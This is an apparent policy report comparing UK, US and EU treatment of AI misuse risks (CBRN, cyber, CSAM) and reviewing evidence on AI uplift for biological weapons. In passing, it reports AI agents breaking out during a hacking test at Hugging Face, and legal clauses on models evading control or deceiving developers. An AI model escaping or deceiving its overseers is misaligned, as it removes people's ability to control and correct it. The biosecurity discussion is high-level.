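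For the most sensitive risks, the government publishes only a combined entry, which plots the average score of several scenarios. It does this to inform planners without revealing to attackers which target would suffer most. CBRN attacks and cyber attacks on infrastructure are both published this way, so the register is less exact about two of the three AI misuse threats than it is about floods.

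An average score can obscure a very severe scenario. The Record, a cyber security news site, described one from an earlier edition, in which an attack on the national electricity transmission system could cut off every consumer without a backup generator. That outcome could be catastrophic, but the combined entry for cyber attacks on infrastructure has only a moderate impact score in both the 2025 and 2026 editions. The combined score therefore does not show how severe the government considers the worst cyber attack to be.

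### Where the 2026 register places the threats

The government published the 2026 register in July. Its matrix identifies each risk by a number, and these are the entries most relevant to AI misuse, with some others for comparison:

| Entry | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic (56) | 5–25% over five years | 5, catastrophic |
| Larger-scale CBRN attacks (7) | Under 5% over two years | 5, catastrophic |
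| Medium-scale CBRN attacks (9) | 1–5% over two years | 4, significant |
| Smaller-scale CBRN attacks (8) | 5–25% over two years | 2, limited |
| Cyber attacks on infrastructure (11) | 5–25% over two years | 3, moderate |
| Disruption to data infrastructure (41) | 5–25% over five years | 4, significant |
| Digital resilience failure (42) | 5–25% over five years | 4, significant |
| Terrorist attacks in public places (3) | Over 25% over two years | 4, significant |

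In the CBRN entries, the worst attacks are the least likely. Britain has experienced small CBRN attacks. In 2006 the former Russian agent Alexander Litvinenko died in London of poisoning with radioactive polonium-210. In 2018 attackers used the nerve agent Novichok against Sergei and Yulia Skripal in Salisbury, and Dawn Sturgess later died after being exposed to it in nearby Amesbury. The Cabinet Office notes that the UK has never had a large-scale deliberate CBRN incident, and considers terrorists more likely to use knives, vehicles or home-made bombs, which is consistent with the high likelihood score for attacks in public places.

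None of these scores covers biological weapons alone. The family of entries that includes the release of a pathogen also includes radiological attacks, such as the one that killed Litvinenko, and chemical attacks, such as the Salisbury poisoning. The combined scores would be a poor measure of AI's effect on biological risk even if officials updated them every month, because they would average any change in that risk with chemical, radiological and nuclear scenarios that AI might affect very differently.

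The register also lists disease outbreaks in different categories depending on their cause. It lists a pandemic as a health risk, a deliberate release as terrorism, and the accidental escape of a pathogen from a laboratory as a systems failure. In the 2025 edition, the laboratory accident had a likelihood under 0.2% and an impact of only 2. The pandemic entry's high scores are chiefly an estimate of how likely and how harmful a new disease would be, but someone looking for the government's view of engineered pandemics could easily mistake them for an estimate of the danger from biological weapons.

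The separation matters less for preparation, because laboratories that can identify an unfamiliar disease and hospitals that can treat large numbers of patients would be useful whatever the origin of the outbreak. Defence Online (2026) reports that the government is putting around £1 billion into health protection under a new pandemic strategy, and £1.83 billion into a network of national biosecurity centres. The government also has a separate assessment of health threats, the UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026), which looks five years ahead and covers infectious diseases and environmental hazards in more detail than the national register.

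Between the 2025 and 2026 editions, the likelihood of the medium-scale CBRN entry fell from 5–25% to 1–5%, and its impact rose from moderate to significant. The government says that new evidence has strengthened several of its assessments of terrorist and state threats, but it does not attribute the change in this entry to AI. The entry is an average across scenarios, so a different mix of scenarios could also have changed its scores. The new scores are therefore not evidence that chatbots have made such attacks worse or that safeguards have made them less likely.

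### The new cyber and digital entries

The 2026 edition includes several new scenarios involving computer systems. Darren Jones, chief secretary to the prime minister, told Parliament that the spread of AI was one reason for updating the register, along with the growing dependence of critical infrastructure on digital systems. Infosecurity Magazine describes three new cyber attacks:

- **Data infrastructure.** Attackers disrupt one or more of the data centres in which many companies keep their equipment, and steal data. Recovery takes days to weeks, and restoring all the information could take years.
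- **Water.** Destructive malware gets into the systems that run a water company's equipment, and staff can no longer see or control what is happening. Recovery could take several months.
- **Policing.** Officers lose access to intelligence and other important information, and the attack compromises investigations and prosecutions. The worst effects last several days.

All three have a likelihood of 5–25% and a moderate impact, the same as the combined entry for cyber attacks on infrastructure. Infosecurity Magazine says "moderate" means up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and costs of hundreds of millions of pounds, which matches the bands in the 2025 edition. It also says that some of the new scenarios could theoretically cause mass casualties. But the impact score combines seven dimensions, so a data centre attack could be rated moderate because of lost services and economic damage,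 even if it caused very few deaths.

Two further entries, disruption to data infrastructure and digital resilience failure, cover breakdowns without an attacker. The entry on digital resilience failure draws on the worldwide IT outage of July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers. In the scenario for that entry, communications, emergency services, border control and financial systems shut down, and smartphones fail widely.

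The government is much less sure about this failure than its place on the matrix suggests. Infosecurity Magazine gives a likelihood anywhere from 1% to over 25%, and an impact from moderate to catastrophic. The matrix score of 4 for each is the middle of these ranges. Even so, the accident ranks above the cyber attacks for impact. The longer period cannot explain the difference, because it affects only likelihood. A mistake in widely used software can reach more systems at once than an attacker who has to break into a particular company.

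Separating accidents from attacks causes the same difficulty for AI as sorting by intention does. Departments would use a different assessment period and method for an AI agent that damaged a network because of a fault than for one that did so under a criminal's direction.

### Why AI has no square of its own

The register covers acute risks, which are distinct events that need an emergency response. In *Climate Change*, a written answer to Parliament, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2025) said these events were likely to occur over the next two to five years. The government treats AI, like climate change and antimicrobial resistance, as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that gradually damages the economy, national security or people's way of life. Climate change can make floods more likely, but emergency services can't respond to it as they would to a flood.

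Chronic risks were part of the register until 2020. The UK government then moved them to a separate process because it thought likelihood and impact scores worked less well for problems that last for decades and affect many other problems. The government calls its July 2025 *Chronic Risks Analysis* its first dedicated assessment of medium- to long-term risks. It covers 26 risks in seven themes and does not place them on a matrix. Officials reviewed the evidence, held workshops on possible futures, and mapped how each risk might affect the others.

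The chapter on AI links the technology to acute entries in the register. Advanced AI might help someone design a biological weapon, which would affect the CBRN entries, and AI could be used to carry out more sophisticated cyber attacks. The chapter also covers biased decisions, job losses, disinformation and the power of a few large technology companies. It does not estimate how much more likely AI makes any of these risks.

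Some of the evidence in the analysis is already old. The chapter on terrorism cites government documents from 2023 to support its warning about biological weapon design. The chapter on cyber threats repeats a 2024 judgement by the National Cyber Security Centre that AI would almost certainly increase the number and impact of cyber attacks over the following two years, a period that has now ended. The government plans to publish a new analysis before the end of the current Parliament, which can run until 2029. That is slow for AI, although it may be soon enough for demographic change.

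A further rule partly makes up for this by requiring the owners of acute risks to provide evidence, whenever officials update the register, of how chronic risks, including AI, make those acute risks worse. The department responsible for a cyber attack scenario should therefore consider whether AI has given attackers new abilities since the last update. This approach is sensible because AI affects many kinds of emergency. Giving it a separate square would mean either counting the same attack twice or combining events that need completely different responses.

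The drawback is that the public cannot see how much AI contributes to a score. The score for cyber attacks on infrastructure might have stayed the same because AI has made little difference, because better defences have cancelled out its effect, or because the increase in risk was too small to reach the next band. Each would call for a different policy, but readers cannot tell from the published score which is correct.

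Not every AI danger develops gradually. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Jarvis (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the 2025 register referred to the challenges of AI as a chronic risk and that the *Chronic Risks Analysis* covered them too. But the break-in at Hugging Face five months later was a discrete event, and a similar one at a hospital network would need an emergency response. According to the 2025 register, advances in AI have implications for both chronic and acute risks, so officials could write an acute AI scenario without changing their definitions.

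### Why abuse imagery has no score

In its chapter on AI, the *Chronic Risks Analysis* lists child sexual abuse material and fraud among the crimes that generative AI can make easier. The analysis also warns, in a chapter on serious and organised crime, that children who spend more time online may have more contact with offenders, and that young children's growing use of electronic devices could expose them to grooming. It does not quantify any of these risks. No entry in the 2025 register concerns child sexual abuse, and neither do the additions to the 2026 edition that Infosecurity Magazine describes.

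The register's method would work poorly for AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Its likelihood score is the chance that something happens at least once in two years, and offenders are already making these images, so the score would be 100%. That would correctly put the risk in the top band, but it wouldn't help planners, who need to know how many children offenders harm, how quickly that number is growing and which measures reduce it.

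Impact would be hard to score for a different reason. Assessors score the harm from a single scenario, but the harm from abuse images accumulates across many separate offences, with no obvious point at which to start or stop counting. A child in an abuse image could count as a casualty, because the casualty count includes effects on mental health, and the behavioural dimension includes public outrage. Even so, one image of one child might not register as a national emergency. All the images made in a year might reach a high score, but the result would then depend largely on the choice of a year instead of a month or a decade.

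Officials could get around this by inventing a more sudden scenario, such as a new app spreading through British schools in a week and pupils using it to make sexual images of thousands of classmates. That event would have a start date and a measurable number of victims, and schools and police might well need an emergency plan for it. The exercise would be useful, but its score would cover only the sudden outbreak, not the abuse that already happens every week.

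Separating acute and chronic risks is therefore a reasonable way for the government to organise its work. An emergency planner can stock medicines for a pandemic or buy generators for a power cut. Reducing abuse imagery depends on police investigations, rules for technology companies and support for victims, which must all continue whether or not there has been a crisis. When a problem is missing from the matrix, officials have assigned it to people with different tools rather than given it a score of zero.

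## How laws define catastrophic risk and treat abuse imagery

For biological weapons and the worst cyber attacks, legislators in California, New York and the European Union describe a very large harm and require AI developers to manage the risk of it. Child sexual abuse material falls under a different kind of law. Legislators ban the material outright, so they don't have to define how much harm is too much, and one image can be enough for a crime.

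### California's definition

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, a catastrophic risk has to meet all of these conditions:

- The risk is "foreseeable and material".
- A developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment of a frontier model" would "materially contribute" to the harm.
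- The harm is "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or property damage and losses above $1 billion.
- The harm arises "from a single incident".
- In that incident, the model gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or commits certain acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Those acts are cyber attacks and anything that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

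A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million.

An event that kills 51 people could count as a catastrophe under California's definition. On deaths alone, it would fall in the moderate impact band of Britain's National Risk Register, two steps below catastrophic, and $1 billion of damage would fall in about the same band. The Californian definition also has no likelihood bands, so "foreseeable and material" could describe a chance of one in ten or one in ten thousand.

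The law excludes harm from information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form, which makes uplift part of the legal definition. A chatbot's answer doesn't count if it repeats a page of a microbiology textbook, but expert help with a step that no textbook explains could count. The public source has to be something other than a foundation model, the statute's term for a broadly trained model that people can adapt to many tasks. A company therefore cannot excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same one.

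The definition covers a model that helps a person with a biological weapon, but it covers a cyber attack only if the model acts without meaningful supervision. Suppose a gang uses a model to find a flaw in a port's software, then directs every step of the attack and causes $2 billion of damage. On a plain reading, the definition excludes that attack, even though it is clearly AI misuse. If the gang gave the model one instruction and left it alone for a week, the attack would probably qualify.

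### What the definition requires of developers

SB 53 requires each large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which explains how the company decides which capabilities are dangerous, tests for them, uses outside assessors and protects its model weights from theft. The developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about any of this. The law does not forbid releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk, but the state can penalise a company for breaking the limits it sets for itself.

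Developers must also report "critical safety incidents". These are harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, death or injury caused by theft of model weights or loss of control of a model, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face may not qualify. It caused no deaths or injuries, so only the deception clause could apply, and OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test at the time. A lawyer could argue that a hacking test is not designed to make a model escape, but a developer could still plausibly decide that it did not have to report this striking incident.

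How much the law achieves depends on what companies write in their frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best scored 34%, the worst 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. The frameworks also concentrated on categories chosen in advance, such as CBRN and cyber attacks, and most companies had almost no process for finding new dangers.

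These scores measure documents rather than conduct, and a young industry was likely to score badly compared with nuclear power. They matter more under SB 53 because it is hard to show that a developer has broken a vague commitment. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that the law is unclear about what counts as a violation. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the state has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI was arguing against making SB 53 the national standard, but its description of the gap is fair, because the duties described above consist mainly of publishing and reporting.

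### New York's version

New York's law uses almost the same definition. The text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same thresholds of more than 50 people or $1 billion, the same single-incident condition and the same list of conduct. Governor Kathy Hochul signed this final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The two states differ more in how they enforce the definition:

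| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 people | More than 50 people |
| Property damage or loss | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Must come from a single incident | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
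| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| In effect from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

New York also bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts. This registration does not require the developer to prove that the model is safe.

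Both states considered higher thresholds. An earlier California Assembly committee analysis of SB 53 put the figure at more than 100 deaths, and TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* described a New York bill aimed at "critical harm", meaning at least 100 people killed or seriously injured. Legislators chose to halve the number without any comparable change in epidemics or computer networks, and they could change it again.

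### The European Union's definition

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk without setting a threshold for deaths or financial damage. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from the developer to the businesses that build on the model and the people who use their products.

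Because the definition is so broad, developers need help applying it. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI) gives them a method. The code is voluntary, but the legal duties behind it are not, and the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting describe it as one way for companies to comply with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers who follow the code must always assess four specified risks:

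- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated attacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

For each risk, the developer estimates likelihood and severity and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer adds safeguards and assesses the risk again. The code's entry on cyber offence includes models that significantly lower the barriers for malicious people. The attack on the port would therefore be relevant under the EU code, even though the gang directed every step itself.

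CSAM is not among the four, but an earlier appendix lists it as an example of risks from illegal, violent or false content. Developers have to draw on these examples when they compile their own list of possible systemic risks. A developer therefore has to consider CSAM, but may conclude that it is not a systemic risk of its model and do nothing further about it.

A developer could reasonably argue for that conclusion, because the risk has to be specific to the most advanced capabilities and offenders can already make abuse images with older and smaller models. The argument is weaker for a new model that makes much more realistic video. The code also lists features that strengthen the case for calling a risk systemic, and some of them fit CSAM well. The harm is difficult or impossible to reverse once people have copied an image, and the risk grows with the number of people a model reaches.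 Another listed feature, that a few people can cause disproportionate harm, fits a biological attack better.

### Why abuse imagery does not reach the American threshold

If 5,000 offenders in one year each used an AI tool to make sexual images of a different child they knew, there would be 5,000 victims, about a hundred times the number in California's definition of catastrophic risk. Under SB 53, these would be 5,000 separate incidents with one victim each, and the law has no rule for adding them up. A single release of nerve agent that seriously injured 51 people would meet the threshold.

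Even without the single-incident condition, the law still would not cover CSAM. Its list of conduct does not include making abuse images, and a court would have to accept psychological harm as "serious injury". Many of the tools offenders use also probably need far less computing power than a frontier model. The case closest to being covered is an AI agent that blackmailed children without human supervision, because extortion is on the list.

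The effect of the condition is easier to see with fraud, because theft by deception is on the list and the losses are easy to add up. If 10,000 criminals each set an AI agent to steal $200,000, the total loss is $2 billion, twice the threshold, but each theft is far below it. Neither state's law defines "incident", so if one agent carried out all 10,000 thefts, a prosecutor could argue that they were a single incident.

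The EU definition has no such condition. A developer or regulator could count the harm to all 5,000 children together as harm to fundamental rights, if the risk was specific enough to advanced models. This is close to the United Nations panel's approach, which is also based on rights.

### British bans on images and tools

Making, possessing or distributing AI-generated CSAM is already a crime in Britain. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers "pseudo-photographs", images that appear to be photographs, however they were made. The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 covers other prohibited images of children, such as drawings. Prosecutors do not need to show that a real child was involved.

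Until 2026, British law banned child sexual abuse images but not AI models made or adapted to generate them. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that offenders take ordinary AI models, train them further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the results to other offenders. Section 72 of the Act makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a "thing" made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. A thing can be a program, a data file or an online service. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. *Online Safety*, a briefing by the law firm Osborne Clarke, notes that the offence applies to companies as well as individuals. Under the Act, a director who consents to a company's offence also commits it.

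The government says the offence will not criminalise AI developers. The wording "made or adapted" supports this, because a general image model was not made for abuse even if it can produce abuse imagery. People who received a tool made or adapted for abuse without asking for it, or who had no reason to suspect what it was, also have a defence. However, a company that releases a general model with weak safeguards, knowing that some customers will exploit them, has probably not committed the offence.

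The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but under section 255 most of its provisions start on dates that ministers set by regulation. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), another law firm's briefing, reported that only certain provisions came into force on 29 June. In August the official text still marked the image-generator offence as prospective, meaning that Parliament had passed it but police could not yet enforce it.

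Other sections will extend the existing offence of possessing a "paedophile manual" to cover guides to making abuse images with AI. Anyone who runs, maintains or moderates an online service intending to facilitate child sexual abuse could face ten years in prison, twice the maximum for the image generator offence. Separate offences deal with "nudification" tools, which make fake intimate images from ordinary photographs, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on them in October.

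In November 2026 Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, proposed tougher rules for how online services deal with CSAM, including AI-generated material. IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026) reported that companies could face fines of up to 10% of their global revenue. For the largest companies, that would be thousands of times the maximum penalty in SB 53, even though CSAM falls outside the American definition of catastrophe.

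The EU's AI Act also combines the two techniques. It sets duties for advanced models and bans a list of practices. In 2026, EU legislators agreed to add "nudification" systems and systems that make CSAM to that list.

### Permission to test

A strict ban on CSAM gets in the way of safety research. A biologist can ask a chatbot dangerous questions to see whether it refuses, and nobody commits a crime if it answers. But the government acknowledged in the House of Lords that people who test whether image models can produce CSAM could face prosecution (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). Developers could therefore find it safer not to test their models for this.

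The government responded with a testing defence, which Hanson (2025) introduced in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*. The clauses cover tests for CSAM, extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. Once Parliament has approved the regulations, ministers can authorise particular organisations to test models under strict conditions. A government press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, gave AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as examples of who might qualify. Ministers can also use this power to let organisations hold the specialised image generators that section 72 bans.

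Authorised testing could produce, for the first time, something like the capability measurements that AISI already publishes for biology and hacking. AISI helped to shape the law. Its *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* also announced a safety protocol for developers and model hosting services, which AISI wrote with Thorn, a child safety organisation. But the defence permits testing without requiring it, so a developer that would prefer not to know the results can still decline to apply.

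### American law and wholly synthetic images

American federal law depends much more on whether a real child appears in the image. It bans, as child pornography, photographs altered to show an identifiable child in a sexual scene. Images of a child who does not exist are harder to prosecute. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on images that merely appeared to show minors, partly because nobody had abused a child to make them. Congress responded in 2003 by banning obscene images of minors, whether or not the minors are real.

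Obscenity is a narrower category than indecency. A jury has to find, among other things, that the material is patently offensive and has no serious artistic, scientific or political value. The Supreme Court held in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that people may possess obscene material in their own homes, but this protection does not cover images of real children. In *United States v. Anderegg*, prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using an AI model to make obscene images of minors. In February 2025 a federal judge relied on *Stanley* to dismiss the charge of private possession, but let the charges of producing and distributing the images go ahead.

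In *AI-generated CSAM after Anderegg*, a sponsored column for police officers, Baker (2026) warns that courts may take years to settle whether such images are a "victimless crime". Gullon-Scott (2026), in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*, uses the sharp contrast with British law to explain how differently investigators in the two countries have to work. A British prosecutor needs to prove that an image is indecent and looks like a photograph of a child, while an American prosecutor may first have to establish whether the child exists, which gets harder as the images become more realistic.

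The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish non-consensual intimate images of identifiable people, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It would help a girl whose classmate ran her photograph through a "nudify" app and posted the result, but it would not apply to an image of an invented child, because there is no identifiable person to make the request.

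### Executive action without a published threshold

The US government has also intervened directly in model releases. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would let the government examine their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most capable models, and the company could not restore them until 1 July. An October analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, called the overall result a licensing system in practice.

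Officials can use export controls, a national security power, without showing that a model might kill or injure more than 50 people. These controls are much faster than SB 53, which would have required Anthropic to publish its risk assessments and left the decision on release to the company. They are also much harder to predict. The testing framework was still unpublished in early November, so outsiders could not tell which biology or hacking test results would delay a model, or compare the government's limits with California's.

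### Whether to keep two legal tracks

The best argument for keeping two tracks is that each suits the harm it deals with. Legislators cannot sensibly ban every answer that might help someone make a pathogen, because doctors and vaccine researchers need many of the same answers. Punishing an attacker afterwards would be too late, since the attack might already have killed thousands of people. It therefore makes sense to place duties on the developer, who can act before an attack. CSAM has no legitimate use to protect, and the image is itself evidence of the crime.

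On this view, leaving CSAM out of the definition of catastrophic risk does not rank it below a cyber attack. A threshold of 50 victims would make no sense for abuse images, because it would imply that 49 victims were tolerable. Someone who makes one such image in Britain can go to prison, while a Californian developer that ignores its own plan for preventing a pandemic faces a civil fine. Under the RAISE Act, developers' duties are additional to those in other laws, so complying with the Act is no defence to a charge involving CSAM.

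Critics can accept all of this and still object to who bears the duties. Criminal law mostly reaches offenders after they have harmed a child, and many are anonymous or abroad. The preventive duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act (assessing a risk before release, publishing the results and reporting incidents) apply only to catastrophic risks. Companies build their safety teams and tests around the risks they must report on. A developer could comply with both laws without publishing anything about whether its image model can produce CSAM. The same is true of fraud and any other harm that reaches a large total through many small crimes.

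The objection is persuasive on prevention, but it does not require legislators to call CSAM a catastrophic risk or decide how many separate injuries equal one disaster. They could keep the ban and add a duty on developers of image and video models to test for CSAM and report the results. Britain has already made such testing possible, and the EU's code already directs developers to consider the risk, but neither requires them to test.

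## The evidence on biological and chemical weapons

California and New York treat expert-level AI help with a biological or chemical weapon as a possible catastrophe, but nobody has recorded an attack that involved such help, so the evidence for the danger is indirect. Researchers have tested what information models can provide, what novices can do with them, and how easily coding agents can rebuild specialised biological tools. The AI company Anthropic has also published cases in which scientists used its models for research that could support a weapons programme. The significance of these findings depends on what else an attacker would need.

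### From intention to release

An attacker has to want to cause mass harm, learn how to do it, obtain the materials, carry out the laboratory work, produce enough of the agent and release it. Failure at any one step can stop the attack. AI could help with most of the steps, but not equally:

| Step | How AI could help | What still stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Very little, though a chatbot might encourage someone who is already tempted | Few people want to cause mass deaths |
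| Knowledge | Explaining published science at the user's level | The user has to recognise wrong answers |
| Materials | Advising on what a project needs | Suppliers' checks, export controls and secure collections |
| Laboratory work | Working out why an experiment failed | Practical skill, equipment, time and the danger to the worker |
| Production | Advising on larger quantities | Specialised equipment, and quality that is hard to maintain |
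| Release | Planning | Agents that break down outdoors, the weather, and public health defences |

Small amounts of help at many steps can matter more than a lot of help at one. Suppose someone who has decided to attack has a 50% chance of succeeding at each of the five remaining steps, which makes their overall chance about 3%. If a model made the knowledge step certain, the overall chance would only double, to about 6%. If the model instead raised the chance at every step to 70%, the overall chance would be about 17%. These numbers are invented, and in reality someone who is good at one step is probably good at others. But the example shows why a model that answers every textbook question may be less worrying than one that is moderately useful throughout a long project.

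Chemical weapons differ from biological ones at the last two steps. A contagious pathogen can spread by itself after a small release, but a chemical agent does not multiply, so an attacker who wants to harm more people has to make and spread more of it. Physical production is therefore a larger part of the difficulty for chemical weapons, and a chatbot can help less with that. Researchers have also studied the chemical risk less, and nearly all the trials with human participants described below concern biology.

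At the materials step, companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences. AI has made this harder because a design model can rewrite a protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar, though the protein may still work the same way. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) tested four screening programs recently updated to detect such rewritten sequences. Two reliably detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, which is better than the US government requests in its framework for DNA suppliers. The other two improved after further upgrades. Horvitz still calls for new methods that do not depend on a sequence resembling a known one. Screening also cannot stop orders placed with suppliers that do not screen.

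### What models know

The UK AI Security Institute wrote two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions, one on biology and one on chemistry, covering experimental design, laboratory techniques and general knowledge. People with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first beat the biologists in early 2024, and by late 2025 the best model scored roughly 61% in biology. Models' chemistry scores were behind but catching up quickly.

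A score of 61% is impressive on a test where experts score 38%, but many of the answers are still poor. An expert might notice a poor answer, but a novice could waste weeks on one. The scores also don't measure uplift, because a novice could have found some of the answers in textbooks.

Troubleshooting tests are closer to laboratory work. Experiments often fail, and published papers seldom explain all the ways they can. AISI asked models what had probably gone wrong in common situations and what to do next. Human experts scored 44% on the biology questions, and the best models scored almost 90% higher. Another version of the test included photographs, such as one of a dish or an instrument, because a beginner may not know how to describe the problem. Models first outperformed experts on that version in mid-2025.

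AISI also found that, from late 2024, models could write feasible protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions). Its researchers checked some protocols in a laboratory. AI agents with search tools could find the components for a routine genetic design but still struggled to complete the design from start to finish.

In most of these tests nobody follows the model's advice, so a correct answer counts even if a beginner would misunderstand it. The results therefore show little about what an untrained person could do with the knowledge. AI models mark the open-ended answers, and AISI says it is still working on how to validate that marking. The results cover models released up to October 2025, so they probably understate what today's models know.

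### Trials with and without AI

Uplift trials address the second problem by comparing people with and without access to AI. Two early trials found no clear benefit. In a 2024 study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest at the research organisation RAND, people who planned an imaginary attack with a chatbot did not produce significantly better plans than people without one. The chatbots often refused to help, which may have hidden some of their ability. In the same year, OpenAI tested 50 biology experts and 50 students on written tasks. Experts with access to a version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than experts without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

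Trials of newer models found large gains on written work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology problems that they could solve at a computer. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a virology protocol. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, went further and put 153 novices in a laboratory, where they attempted a series of tasks that model part of the work of producing a virus. All three compared AI users with people who had the internet alone:

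| Trial | Measure | Result | Ratio and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Correct answers | Over 17% with AI, about 5% without | Odds 4.16 times as high (2.63–6.87) |
| AISI | Feasible written protocol | Higher with AI | Odds 4.7 times as high (2.8–7.9) |
| Hong and colleagues | Core laboratory tasks completed | 4 of 77 people with AI, 5 of 76 without | Success rate 0.79 times as high (0.24–2.62) |

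The odds in the table compare successes with failures. A 5% success rate means odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives a success rate of about 18%. That is a large improvement, though the novices still got most answers wrong. The gain varied by test. On one about practical virology, novices with AI scored 0.277 out of 1 and those without scored 0.051.

Zhang and colleagues could compare the novices with experts on four sets of problems, and the novices with AI outperformed the experts on three. However, the models often scored higher alone than when a novice used them. Evidently, the novices did not ask the right questions or did not trust correct answers. This gap could narrow as people get used to AI, or as AI agents do more of the task without asking for instructions.

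The laboratory trial had very different results. Hong and colleagues chose their main measure in advance, so they could not pick the most interesting result afterwards. On that measure, the AI group did slightly worse. But only nine people in the trial finished the core tasks, so the estimate is very imprecise. The data are compatible both with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters and with AI more than doubling it. Even if ten people had finished with AI and five without, the difference could easily have been due to chance.

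Success rates on four of the five individual tasks were somewhat higher with AI. The clearest difference was in growing cells. Among people who stayed for the full study, 51 of 64 succeeded with AI and 40 of 64 without. This comparison should be treated with some caution because it leaves out everyone who gave up and is one of several. Across all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. A gain of that size at every step could add up to a substantial advantage, as in the hypothetical attack, but there was no sign of this in the number of people who finished.

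AISI has reported a more worrying finding from its own laboratory studies, in which novices succeeded at hard tasks with a model's help, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. AISI did not publish the figures alongside that statement, so readers cannot tell how many participants would have succeeded without AI. Those who asked the model more questions may also have been more determined.

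Experts are in some ways a more serious concern than novices because they already have the practical skills that novices lack. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a safety document published with the model in 2026, describes a trial in which PhD-level biologists planned a catastrophic biological scenario on paper. Those with the model scored 0.64 out of 1, against 0.37 for those with only the internet, but even the best plans were not fully viable. There is still very little evidence about how much AI helps trained biologists in the laboratory, which is probably the most important gap in this research.

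### What "could not rule out" means

Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025, including Anthropic with Claude Opus 4 in May and OpenAI with ChatGPT Agent in July. They did so because, as Bengio and colleagues put it, testing "could not rule out" that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This phrase mainly describes what the tests could establish, rather than what the models can do.

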